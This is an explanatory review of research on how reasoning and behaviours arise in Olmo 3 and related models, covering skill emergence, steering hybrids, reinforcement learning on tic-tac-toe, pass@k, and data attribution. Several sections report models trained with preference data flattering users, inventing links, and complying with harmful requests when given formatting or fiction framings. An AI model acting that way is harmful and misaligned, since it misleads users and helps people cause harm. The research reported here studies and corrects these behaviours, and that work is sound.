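The researcher in the invented example could tell when a mechanism appeared because she had every measurement at every checkpoint. Each published study provides only some of these measurements. Together, the studies suggest that a base model already contains much of what a reasoning model uses, and that training it to imitate another model's reasoning traces adds more. Reinforcement learning then seems mostly to change when the model uses what it has. But most of this evidence comes from models other than Olmo 3, and almost none comes from Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning checkpoints.

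### Which skills come first in pretraining

*MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) introduced a mathematics test based on the Common Core, a school curriculum that 41 US states use. The test covers 44 skills, from comparing two numbers between 1 and 10 in kindergarten to solving pairs of linear equations in eighth grade. A program generated each problem and its answer in symbols, and GPT-4 turned most of them into word problems. The team first ran the test on checkpoints of Pythia 12B and later on OLMo checkpoints. According to Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025), the skills tended to appear in roughly the order schools teach them, with simple arithmetic before algebra, even though the training data was jumbled.

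This could just mean that harder problems take longer to get right. Mishra and colleagues found that finished models averaged 87% accuracy on kindergarten problems and 38% on eighth-grade ones. A skill with a low final score will usually reach any fixed accuracy level late. To show that one skill builds on another, researchers need tasks whose parts they can test separately.

In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed 53 simple tasks of this kind, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite ones, such as making the same change and then capitalizing the result. They tested three sizes of OLMo 2, Olmo 3 7B and several older models at about 20 checkpoints each, all from the first trillion tokens of pretraining. In the main comparison, they counted a skill as present from the first checkpoint at which accuracy exceeded 80%.

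Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words. Logic and factual knowledge came later, and multistep arithmetic was among the last. To compare the order in two models, they used a rank correlation, which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of skills and d is the difference between a skill's positions in the two orders. If two models learn four skills in the same order except for one swap of neighbours, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Across all 45 pairs of models, the average was 0.81.

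Olmo 3 7B had a correlation of 0.93 with OLMo 2 7B and 0.92 with Crystal, a 7B model that another group trained on a mix with more code. Its correlation with OLMo 2 1B, from Ai2's previous generation, was only 0.75. Size therefore seems to matter at least as much as the training data. Part of the agreement may come from the scoring, though. Liu and colleagues ranked all the skills a model never mastered as tied for last, so two models that fail the same hard tasks will look alike.

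The agreement also depends on using a fixed accuracy level to date each skill. When Liu and colleagues instead used the point at which a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the correlations fell substantially. A weak model can reach most of its best score early simply because that score is low. The consistent order is therefore the order in which skills become usable, and models may begin learning them in a different order.

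The composite tasks fit the idea of building blocks fairly well. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite skill appeared no earlier than either of its two components. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in three before both. Either the accuracy level used to date the skills is wrong for some of them, or the model sometimes solves the composite task without doing the intended steps.

For each task, Liu and colleagues also averaged the model's activations at the last token of correctly answered prompts, which gives a vector that roughly represents the task. They then predicted the whole learning curve of a composite task from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. For Olmo 3 7B, the predictions missed the true accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on average. When they used only simple tasks, the error rose to 21.5 points. Composite tasks apparently share something that their components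 lack, perhaps the chaining of steps.

Tasks with similar internals develop on similar schedules. Liu and colleagues suggest that a skill passes the accuracy level when a circuit for it forms, which is plausible, but they did not follow any circuit through training. Their results help show when arithmetic develops, but they can't show when backtracking does, because the checkpoints cover only about a sixth of Olmo 3's pretraining and stop long before midtraining, when Ai2 added thinking traces.

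### How much a base model can do with help

The large gains on school arithmetic that Mao and colleagues found for OLMo 2 suggest that, by the end of pretraining, a model already has much of what reinforcement learning builds on. Researchers can test what the base model already has by leaving its weights unchanged and measuring how well it reasons with a little guidance.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, did this with nine pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a reasoning model trained from it. Their hybrid model works as follows:

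1. They average the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its traces and train a very small sparse autoencoder on the averages. Its 5 to 15 features serve as categories of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result.
2. They run both models on the reasoning model's traces and mark the tokens where the two predict different continuations. The strongest feature at each such token gives its category.
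3. For each category, they find one vector that makes the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's next token when they add it to the base model's activations. A small network sets the strength.
4. To solve a new problem, both models predict each token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations select a category, and the base model writes the token with that category's vector added.

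The share of the gap that the hybrid recovers is

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

Four of the reasoning models came from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that applies reinforcement learning directly to base models. For these, the hybrid recovered an average of 76% of the gap across three mathematics tests. The paper reports 11% for models made by supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's responses, but the individual results for the four fine-tuned models average 8.5%. The average matches the published 11% only if it includes QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training.

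These averages mix models of very different strength. Open-Reasoner-Zero's smallest model scored only 9 points higher than its base on MATH-500, which leaves little for a hybrid to recover. One fine-tuned model improved by more than 60 points. The fairest comparison is between the three reasoning models that started from Qwen2.5-32B and ended with similar scores.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base, MATH-500 (%) | Hybrid (%) | Reasoning model (%) | Gap recovered, MATH-500 | Gap recovered, GSM8K |
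|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL only | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% | 94% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% | 29% |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT only | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% | 32% |

The hybrid recovers about four times as much of the MATH-500 gap for the model trained only by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitation adds new ones. The earlier abstract of *Base models know how to reason, thinking models learn when* applied the first conclusion to reasoning models in general, so the newer claim is considerably narrower.

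Venhoff and colleagues ran good control experiments on two Open-Reasoner-Zero models. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap, but recovery fell to between 20 and 28% when the category was chosen at random at each disagreement. With random vectors of the same length, the hybrid did worse than the base model. The method therefore depends on both the particular vectors and using the right one at each disagreement.

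Even so, the title overstates the result. The reasoning model runs alongside the base model throughout and determines where to intervene, how strongly, and which category to use. It intervenes on only 5 to 12% of tokens, but those are the tokens where the base model would have written something else. Detecting when to backtrack is also a large part of the ability to backtrack. If a vector makes the base model reconsider just after a mistake, something had to detect the mistake, and in the hybrid that could have been the reasoning model.

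Much of the improvement on harder problems also remains unexplained. The hybrids for the 7B and 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero models recovered around 90% of the gap on GSM8K but only 49 to 60% on the two harder tests. The unrecovered part could be new mechanisms, or sequences of steps too complicated for a handful of vectors to reproduce. The low recovery for fine-tuned models is similarly ambiguous, because Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method of finding vectors may work less well for those models.

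In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ward, Lin and colleagues report that they computed a steering vector from a base model's activations and added it to both the base model and the reasoning model made from it. Only the reasoning model backtracked. The direction thus existed before the extra training, but the base model's later layers did not turn it into backtracking. This does not contradict the hybrid results, because Venhoff and colleagues optimized their vectors to make the base model write what the reasoning model would have written. Whether the base model "has" backtracking depends on whether having the direction is enough or the model must also backtrack in response to it.

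Neither result shows that pretraining on ordinary text is enough to produce reasoning mechanisms. All four Open-Reasoner-Zero models start from Qwen2.5, whose private training data may well contain thinking traces. Researchers could test this directly with Olmo 3 by building the hybrid from the checkpoint at the end of pretraining and again from the one at the end of midtraining, with an RL-Zero model as the guide both times. If only the second hybrid worked, the mechanisms would have come from midtraining.

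### What imitation adds

The results on imitation may be more relevant to Olmo 3 Think than those on pure reinforcement learning, because it learned from more than two million responses by other models before its reinforcement learning began. QwQ-32B is the closest match among the nine pairs, and its hybrid recovered only about a fifth of the gap. Some of Olmo 3 Think's mechanisms are therefore probably absent from its base model, and researchers could look for their first appearance during SFT.

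Circuit analysis supports this expectation. Park and colleagues (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning creates many new attention heads for reasoning, while reinforcement learning activates far fewer. Hu and colleagues add that under GRPO the set of heads kept changing through repeated rounds of activation, evaluation and adjustment.

The difference could partly reflect how much each kind of training changes the model. Reinforcement learning typically changes far fewer weights than SFT, so it might produce fewer new heads even if it created them in the same way. A fairer comparison would match the two by total weight change or by improvement in score. Ai2's DPO-only and RL-only versions of the 7B model suit a comparison matched by score, because their AIME 2025 scores are almost equal.

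Hu and colleagues describe several studies in which supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved performance on the training tasks but reduced it on unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning afterwards recovered part of the loss. Jin and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, link both changes to the direction of the largest component in the model's weight matrices, which SFT rotates and reinforcement learning rotates part of the way back. If SFT continues until the model overfits, reinforcement learning no longer fully restores performance.

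A mechanism's first appearance in a post-training series may not show when it first formed. A feature could be strong in the base model, weaken during SFT and return during reinforcement learning. Someone who compared only the SFT and final checkpoints would report it as new. Every such comparison should therefore include the base model, even when the question is only about reinforcement learning.

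Hu and colleagues cite a finding by Nepal and colleagues that the layers most important for mathematical reasoning are largely fixed after pretraining. They also cite a finding that reasoning models make effective use of about as many layers as their base models. If so, the extra computation comes from writing more tokens, with about the same computation per token. This fits a model that applies existing components more often, though a layer can stay important while the computation inside it changes.

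In a study that the survey also summarizes, Zhang and co-workers found that reinforcement learning changes the size of activations in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They link this change to better generalization than SFT provides. It also makes checkpoints harder to compare, because a feature's strength can rise when activations grow overall, even if the feature is no more important relative to the others.

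### Who has opened Olmo 3's own checkpoints

The studies so far divide by what kind of checkpoint they use, and only a few use Olmo 3 at all.

| Study | Model | Checkpoints | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B base and nine others | about 20 within pretraining | task accuracy and task vectors |
| Dalton | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | SFT and final | probes and patching for addition |
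| *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* | Olmo 3 7B Think | SFT, DPO, 13 within reinforcement learning, final | the model's responses only |
| Venhoff and colleagues | other groups' models | before and after reasoning training | steering with a hybrid model |
| Nagar and Tan | small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models | eight from their own training runs | SAE features, probes and patching |

Only *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* uses the intermediate checkpoints from Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning, and it does not examine the model's internals. No published study appears to have tracked an internal feature across those checkpoints or the RL-Zero ones. Claims about what reinforcement learning does inside Olmo 3 are therefore extrapolated from its stage checkpoints or from other models.

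### Following features through reinforcement learning on tic-tac-toe

Nagar and Tan come closest to the missing study, though on a toy problem, tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so a program can find the best move in each and label every position with any property a good player might notice. They trained three instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 2,240 steps, rewarding a legal or best move and the correct format.

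With the response format enforced, the untrained models chose a best move 0.4 to 8% of the time, and the trained models did so 27 to 76% of the time. These scores don't show what changed inside the models.

Nagar and Tan decomposed the activations with SAEs, projected the result onto a map of positions and asked which properties separated positions along its main axis. They measured this with an F-statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation inside each group. A larger number means a cleaner separation. These are the values at layer 12 of the best model:

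| Property of the position | Before training | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 366 | 316 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 1,686 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation, such as a threat to block | 82 | 181 | 194 |
| Symmetry class | 26 | 9 | 12 |

The stage of the game became far more prominent. Information about whose turn it was faded at this layer but became prominent again in later ones. Both are easy to read off the prompt. The signal for the strategic situation more than doubled but remained weak. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models got better at using information already in the prompt and did not develop strategic reasoning.

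Their second test is more convincing, because a map of this kind can distort distances. They trained probes directly on the raw activations and scored them by AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Before reinforcement learning, probes already identified the turn and the stage of the game perfectly. For the properties with room to improve, including the strategic situation, no score changed by more than 0.005 during training. This suggests that reinforcement learning rearranged the information without adding to it, at least where they measured.

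The causal tests make the conclusion about prompt information harder to accept. Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copied activations from one board's run into the other's at the point where the model gives its answer. At layer 25 of 28, the model switched to the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without copying and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Copying activations at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing. Pushing activations along the middle-layer direction associated with whose turn it was also left the move unchanged.

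It is therefore not known whether the features that changed most cause the better moves. Interventions near the end of the network can alter the decision, but the most visible reorganization happens in the middle. A reorganized middle layer could still affect the decision by a route that these tests missed, since they did not include pushing along the direction for the stage of the game. The improvement from a few per cent to as much as 76% is still unexplained.

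The best model's moves suggest that it learned more than a few tricks for easy positions. Allowing for chance, it got 40% of the way from random play to perfect play on positions with five or more legal moves, and 30% on positions with at most two. But what it learned was closely tied to the wording of the prompt. It gave corresponding moves on rotated or reflected versions of a board barely more than half the time, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the board was drawn in text characters.

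Nagar and Tan also read the activations for their maps and probes at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. As they acknowledge, this would miss anything the model works out in its trace. For example, the model might find a fork only by trying moves one at a time. In a reasoning model, the trace is where one would most expect reinforcement learning to have an effect, so their negative result applies only to what the model represents on reading the board.

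The same experiment on Olmo 3's mathematics RL-Zero model would need measurements at several points in the trace, such as just after a planted error. It would also lack tic-tac-toe's great advantage, a complete list of positions to check against.

### Steady changes in weights, sudden changes in behaviour

Weight comparisons are a third kind of evidence on reinforcement learning. Several of the 2026 papers on update rank report that the largest component of each weight change accounts for most of the gain in reasoning and grows almost linearly. Hu and colleagues cite Cai and colleagues (2025) for the same pattern. Venhoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which an adapter with one component per weight matrix recovered 73 to 90% of a reasoning model's performance.

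A single component of the update, σuvᵀ, links one input direction v to one output direction u. If the base model already uses v to represent a signal, such as an unexpected result, the update can connect that signal to a new response without having to create it. This is a natural way for a model to learn when to use an old mechanism. It doesn't prove that the model learned only this, because a large model has hundreds of weight matrices, and hundreds of such connections acting together could compute something quite new.

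A straight path through the weights also doesn't imply a gradual change in behaviour. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the model's tendency to backtrack after a certain mistake grows in proportion to the training step t, and that the probability is

p = σ(−6 + 0.01t)

Here σ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

| Step | Position on the straight path | Probability of backtracking |
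|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 200 | −4 | 2% |
| 400 | −2 | 12% |
| 600 | 0 | 50% |
| 800 | 2 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 98% |

The underlying change is the same size in every interval, but most of the change visible in the responses occurs between steps 400 and 800. Someone who sees only the responses could call step 600 an "aha moment", even though nothing special happens in the weights at that step.

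Hu and colleagues describe studies that find two phases in reinforcement learning. Responses first get shorter while the model quickly improves at basic steps, then get longer as it slowly learns to use planning phrases to connect those steps. In these accounts, the aha moment occurs in the second phase. The phases may be real, but a jump in behaviour alone can't establish them. Researchers would also want to see the internal signal change pace or direction at the same time, which they can check using closely spaced checkpoints with public weights.

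### Does reinforcement learning add ability or sharpen it?

The question of whether new mechanisms appear during reinforcement learning is closely tied to the debate over pass@k. Hu and colleagues trace the sharpening view, that training only brings out existing ability, to Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that base models caught up with their RLVR-trained versions at large k. In later studies from the survey that extend this view, supervised fine-tuning widens the range of solutions a model tries, and reinforcement learning narrows it again.

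Cui and colleagues, also in the survey, argue that this narrowing limits how far performance can rise. They track entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and find that performance rises as entropy falls. The training algorithm gives a reason to expect the limit, because practically identical rollouts all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

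Against this, Hu and colleagues cite Liu and co-workers (2025), who found solutions after reinforcement learning that they could not get from the base model. Such a finding can never be fully conclusive, because a defender of the sharpening view can always argue that more samples from the base model would have found the answer. If a base model fails n times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, or about 0.3% after 1,024 failures.

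But at a success rate of 0.3%, only about one in 40 groups of eight rollouts would contain a correct answer, so training would seldom reinforce it directly. If reinforcement learning still raises the rate to 50%, the model must have carried over something from other problems. This makes it hard to justify calling the improvement "sharpening" just because the answer was already possible in principle.

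Pass@k is also unreliable at very large k on this kind of test. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. With 1,024 attempts per problem, random guessing would give a pass@k of about 64%. A base model doesn't guess evenly, but its successes at that k may still have little to do with reasoning. Researchers comparing models at large k should check the working as well as the answer.

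Experiments on artificial tasks suggest when reinforcement learning goes beyond sharpening. In work by Yuan and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, which the survey offers as a reconciliation, models learned basic operations through supervised fine-tuning, then had to combine them during reinforcement learning. These models could handle unfamiliar combinations, but when the fine-tuning data instead contained complete solutions, reinforcement learning generalized poorly. The errors that remained after reinforcement learning were also more often mistakes in a basic operation, as one would expect if the model had learned to combine the operations correctly.

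Olmo 3 Think, whose SFT examples contain complete traces, gives mixed evidence on whether this holds for full-sized models. Reinforcement learning did little to improve the 7B model's competition mathematics, but it produced large gains on IFBench, whose constraints Ai2 had kept out of training. One possible reason is that instruction-following skills are easy to combine. A model that can already count sentences and avoid a given word may only have to learn to do both at once.

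Much of the dispute comes from using pass@k to settle two different questions. It measures which answers a model can reach, but not whether the components behind those answers existed before reinforcement learning. A model could reach new answers by combining old components, as in the artificial tasks. It could also gain a new mechanism without solving any new problems, by replacing an unreliable method with a better one on problems it already solved occasionally.

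The dispute mostly leaves out DPO, which raised Olmo 3's pass@k on AIME before reinforcement learning started, according to Ai2's own results. Greater reliability on problems the model sometimes solved could explain the rise, as it could for RL-Zero. But DPO could also have introduced new material, because its preferred responses came from Qwen3 32B, while reinforcement learning uses only what Olmo itself writes. If some newly solved AIME problems depend on a method that the SFT model almost never used and the DPO model uses often, the 200,000 preference pairs are the place to look for that method's origin.

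## Tracing a capability or behaviour back to its training data

If DPO gave Olmo 3 a new way to solve problems, the examples responsible are among 200,000 preference pairs. Data attribution methods estimate which training examples produced a given behaviour. Researchers can search the data for text that the model repeats, use gradients to estimate how each example affected the model, or compare the model's activations for each example with those for the behaviour. Each method yields candidate examples, and the best way to check them is to remove them and retrain the model.

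### Matching text with OlmoTrace

OlmoTrace, a tool in Ai2's online playground, searches Olmo's training data for passages that match a response word for word. Ai2 claims that with it "you can see not only what the model is doing, but why".

In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reports a less impressive result. He asked the 32B Think model to write his conference biography, and it wrongly said he had co-founded Cohere and worked for Anthropic. OlmoTrace found documents containing phrases from the response, such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", but none of them was about him. The matches show that the wording is common but don't identify the source of the false claims.

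Exact matching is useful for checking whether a model could have copied something, such as the answer to a benchmark problem, but it is a poor test of influence. A document can share a phrase with the response by coincidence, or teach a method without sharing any of the response's words. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) searched 2.5 billion pretraining tokens for documents that influenced two models, of 7 and 35 billion parameters, on three simple kinds of mathematics problem. It concludes that the models learned from documents that demonstrate similar procedures. OlmoTrace would therefore miss a worked solution to a different equation, even though that document could have influenced the response a great deal.

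### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the model would differ if one training example had counted slightly more. In its standard form,

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and q is the answer to explain. L measures how badly the model predicts each text, and the gradient ∇L lists how L changes with each weight. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves as the weights change. A positive result means giving z more weight in training would make q more likely.

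Suppose a model has only two weights, ∇L(q) is (2, 1), and training examples A and B have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without H, A scores 2 and B scores 1. If H has 4 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the scores become 2/4 = 0.5 for A and 1/0.5 = 2 for B. B now ranks higher because the same gradient moves the second weight further than the first.

For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, describe several such methods. TracIn leaves out H and adds up gradient products over saved checkpoints:

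Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(q, θₖ) · ∇L(z, θₖ)

where θₖ is the set of weights at checkpoint k and ηₖ is the learning rate there. It therefore depends on the kind of checkpoint series that Ai2 publishes. LESS compares gradients in a similar way but accounts for Adam, the usual optimizer. TrackStar, the method of *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combines a correction for the optimizer's state with an approximation of H for the task in question. It covered more than 160 billion tokens of pretraining data for an 8-billion-parameter model.

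The formula assumes that training has settled at the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, which isn't true of language models. It also treats the effect of a group of examples as the sum of their separate effects, but if a thousand documents teach the same skill, removing a hundred may change nothing because the other nine hundred are enough to teach it.

### Comparing examples with behaviour in activation space

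Xiao and Aranguri compare activations instead of gradients. Their method is designed for DPO and uses both responses in each preference pair:

v_behaviour = a(response after DPO) − a(response before DPO)

v_pair = a(preferred response) − a(rejected response)

score = (v_behaviour · v_pair) / (‖v_behaviour‖ ‖v_pair‖)

Here a(·) is the average activation at one layer while the pre-DPO model processes the prompt and response. A score near 1 means the difference within the training pair points in the same direction as the change in behaviour, and a score near −1 means it points in the opposite direction.

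This is much cheaper than computing gradients. Xiao and Aranguri estimate that ranking 378,341 preference pairs costs about $30, compared with $320 for LESS. But the score measures only similarity. If the model already strongly favours the preferred response in a pair, it learns little from that pair during DPO, however high the score.

### Removing the data and training again

The direct test of an attribution is to remove the top-ranked examples, retrain from the same starting checkpoint and measure the behaviour again. Researchers also need a run with the same number of random examples removed, because a smaller dataset can change the model by itself. The useful quantity is

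effect of targeting = (rate after random removal) − (rate after targeted removal)

A clear effect from removing the flagged data is strong evidence that the behaviour depends on it. If there is no effect, the method may have picked the wrong examples, the remaining data may teach the same thing, or the starting checkpoint may already have the behaviour in a form that almost any further training would bring out.

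Retraining is practical for DPO and SFT but not for pretraining on 5.93 trillion tokens, so researchers study pretraining data through unlearning, which trains the finished model to predict chosen documents less well. Unlearning is a weaker test because it can show that damaging what the model learned from a document impairs an ability, but not how the model would have developed without that document.

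### Social reasoning in Olmo 3's pretraining data

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, used TrackStar to find which pretraining text supports social reasoning in Olmo 3 7B. They ran it with *Bergson* (2026), an open-source data attribution library. They sorted the deduplicated corpus of about 1.26 billion documents into 576 categories, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each, 5.68 million in all. They then averaged the influence scores within each category because scores for single documents were too noisy.

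They repeated this for four multiple-choice benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science. The other two, the social-science and STEM parts of the general benchmark MMLU, mostly test knowledge.

Matlin and colleagues found that, across the 576 categories, influence scores for SocialIQA correlated only weakly with those for the other three benchmarks (0.06 to 0.22), while scores for those three correlated strongly with one another (0.76 to 0.86). The most influential category for SocialIQA was text labelled as both literature and customer support, which scored 16 standard deviations above the average category for SocialIQA but below average for the other three benchmarks.

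These averages don't show how much each category contributed in total. The largest category in the corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, but the sample gives almost all of them equal weight. A rare kind of document could therefore have a high average influence and still account for little of what the model learned.

For the unlearning test, the team trained the base model to forget the 200 most influential documents in each topic. They used LoRA, a low-compute form of training that leaves the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them. For comparison, they did the same with 1,000 random documents from each topic (HCAI-Lab, *Capabilibara*, 2026, the project's data page). The figures below are medians over 24 topics with three random seeds each.

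| Benchmark | Extra accuracy lost by forgetting influential documents (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The SocialIQA result, a median of 1.6 points over all topics, is small (about 160 of the benchmark's 10,000 questions) but convincing, especially since the sets of random documents were five times as large. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes the test only for literature, where forgetting influential documents also hurt more than forgetting random ones.

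The test mostly failed on the other benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the other reasoning benchmark, forgetting the influential documents reduced performance slightly less than forgetting random ones. The study is therefore good evidence about the sources of one ability, but not yet a general method for tracing reasoning. Matlin and colleagues also tested two other models with public data. Targeted forgetting was again selective, but the influential categories were different, so the link between literature and social reasoning may not hold beyond Olmo. The project took about 37,000 GPU-hours, which is more compute than many academic groups have.

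### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2's preference data

Xiao and Aranguri could run the stronger test because they studied DPO. They found that OLMo 2 7B sometimes complied with harmful requests after DPO if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". The SFT model almost always refused these requests. On 120 such prompts, with 100 responses each, the DPO model complied 7.63% of the time.

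They averaged v_behaviour over 150 other prompts of this kind into a single direction. Adding it to the SFT model's activations raised harmful compliance from 0 to 29% when the prompt included the formatting instruction, but had little effect otherwise. The direction could therefore produce the behaviour before DPO. They then ranked all the preference pairs by their similarity to this direction, changed the top-ranked ones and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

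| How they chose the pairs | Harmful responses after removing 3,000 pairs (%) | After removing 12,000 (%) | After removing 30,000 (%) | After swapping labels on 30,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| Activations | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity ratings by a language model | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 |

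Many of the top-ranked pairs looked mislabelled. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* summarizes one in which the prompt asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, the preferred response complies, and the rejected one declines.

Removing 30,000 pairs, 8% of the data, cut the harmful rate by 63% from the original 7.63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs cut it by 78%, but this overstates the benefit of targeting, because swapping 30,000 random pairs cut the rate by 35%. Compared with the random runs, targeted removal lowered the rate by 3.8 percentage points and targeted swapping by 3.3. Swapping, unlike removal, also slightly reduced school mathematics scores, so removal was probably the better fix.

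The results also vary between training runs. Removing random pairs gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, and the published confidence intervals cover variation between prompts, not between runs. Small differences between methods are therefore unreliable, but the gap between activation-based and random removal at 30,000 pairs is too large to dismiss. LESS did worse with 30,000 pairs removed than with 12,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest this is because gradient scores become noisy for examples less similar to the behaviour.

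### Predicting what preference data will teach

A related approach predicts a behaviour from the data before training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues did this with Dolci, Ai2's post-training data, in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's SFT set and trained a sparse autoencoder on one of its layers. They then ran both responses in each preference pair through the model and grouped features that tended to occur together.

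For each pair, they counted how many features in a group were active in the preferred response, subtracted the number active in the rejected one, and divided by the size of the group. If a group has four features, of which three are active only in the preferred response and one is active in both, the result u is 3/4. They also grouped pairs with similar content and computed

Δ = (average u inside a group of pairs) − (average u in all other pairs)

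A large positive Δ predicts that DPO will strengthen those features on that kind of content. The subtraction matters because preferred responses may be longer and so activate more features of every kind.

They then ran DPO and measured how the features changed in the model's own responses. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). A version that started from the content of the prompt had an R² of only 0.58. Many of its groups covered about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model much.

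An R² of 0.9 is impressive but easy to overinterpret. DPO makes preferred responses more likely, so features common in those responses should grow. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the result doesn't show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

The method also uncovered behaviours nobody was looking for. After DPO, the models complied more often with harmful requests framed as fiction, invented web links on sensitive topics and praised users for nonsensical physics theories. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that changes to the data or training restored the refusals but only partly fixed the invented links and the flattery.

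Goodfire mostly used Llama models in these experiments rather than Olmo. The Llama models had 8 to 70 billion parameters, and the largest was trained on Tülu 3 data. Ai2 (2026) describes the weaker refusals as a problem in Olmo, but the R² of 0.9 comes from Llama-3.1-8B. The Dolci set had about 260,000 pairs and the one for Olmo 3 Think had 200,000, so they were apparently different sets. The predictions would need another test before anyone applied them to Olmo 3 Think.

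### When targeted removal does no better than chance

A 2026 experiment on Olmo 3 7B's SFT stage gave much less encouraging results. The researchers trained the midtrained base model with LoRA on a 1% sample of the Think SFT data, about 25,000 examples. They chose several behaviours that became more common during training, such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of an issue, and using bold text. They ranked the examples with four methods: an influence function, a probe, activation differences and a language-model judge. Then they removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained.

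Targeted removal of training data was generally no better than random removal, whichever method was used. The main exception was refusing harmful requests. Training only on coding examples still produced many of the same conversational habits. Even deleting the bold markers from training documents didn't make the model use bold less often, although a quick outside replication found that deleting them from other parts of the data did.

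In a control experiment, all four methods reduced harmful answers more than removing data at random did. A model trained on 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones gave harmful answers on unrelated topics 18.7% of the time. Removing a random half of the data lowered this rate to 13.9%. Removing the half that each method ranked highest lowered it to 12.2% for the influence function, 6.1% for the activation method, 2.7% for the probe and zero for the judge.

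The researchers' best guess is that SFT mostly shifts the model into the role of an assistant, and that the conversational habits come with the role. Olmo's midtraining data already contained instructions and chat-style answers, so the base model had probably learned the role before SFT. But midtraining can't be the whole explanation, because when they ran SFT on the checkpoint from before midtraining, the model needed four times as much training to behave coherently as an assistant but then showed mostly the same habits.

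### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison can identify the cause.

| Experiment | Target | Training | Targeted versus random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, DPO (Xiao and Aranguri) | harmful compliance with one kind of prompt | repeat of the full DPO stage | clearly better |
| Olmo 3 7B, pretraining (Matlin and colleagues) | accuracy on four benchmarks | unlearning with LoRA | better on SocialIQA, weak or no effect on the others |
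| Olmo 3 7B, SFT | broad conversational habits | LoRA on 1% of the data | mostly no better |
| Olmo 3 7B, SFT | refusal | LoRA on 1% of the data | better |

The refusal result is the most informative because it comes from the same set-up as the failures, and it shows that targeted removal can work with SFT, LoRA and a small sample. Removal probably worked here because relatively few examples teach refusal. To check this, the researchers added the top-ranked refusal examples to the coding-only data, and the refusals returned. A habit such as a reassuring tone may be present in almost every response, in which case no small set of examples is responsible for it.

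The training stage probably matters too. SFT can teach the model anything in a response, whereas in DPO whatever the two responses share largely cancels out, as in delta learning. Bold text survived filtering in the SFT experiment but was easier to control in DPO. Bhalla and colleagues brought bold text and similar formatting back towards the SFT model's rates by leaving selected tokens out of training or adjusting the reward. But they only had to undo an increase from DPO, whereas the SFT experiment tried to prevent the habit from appearing.

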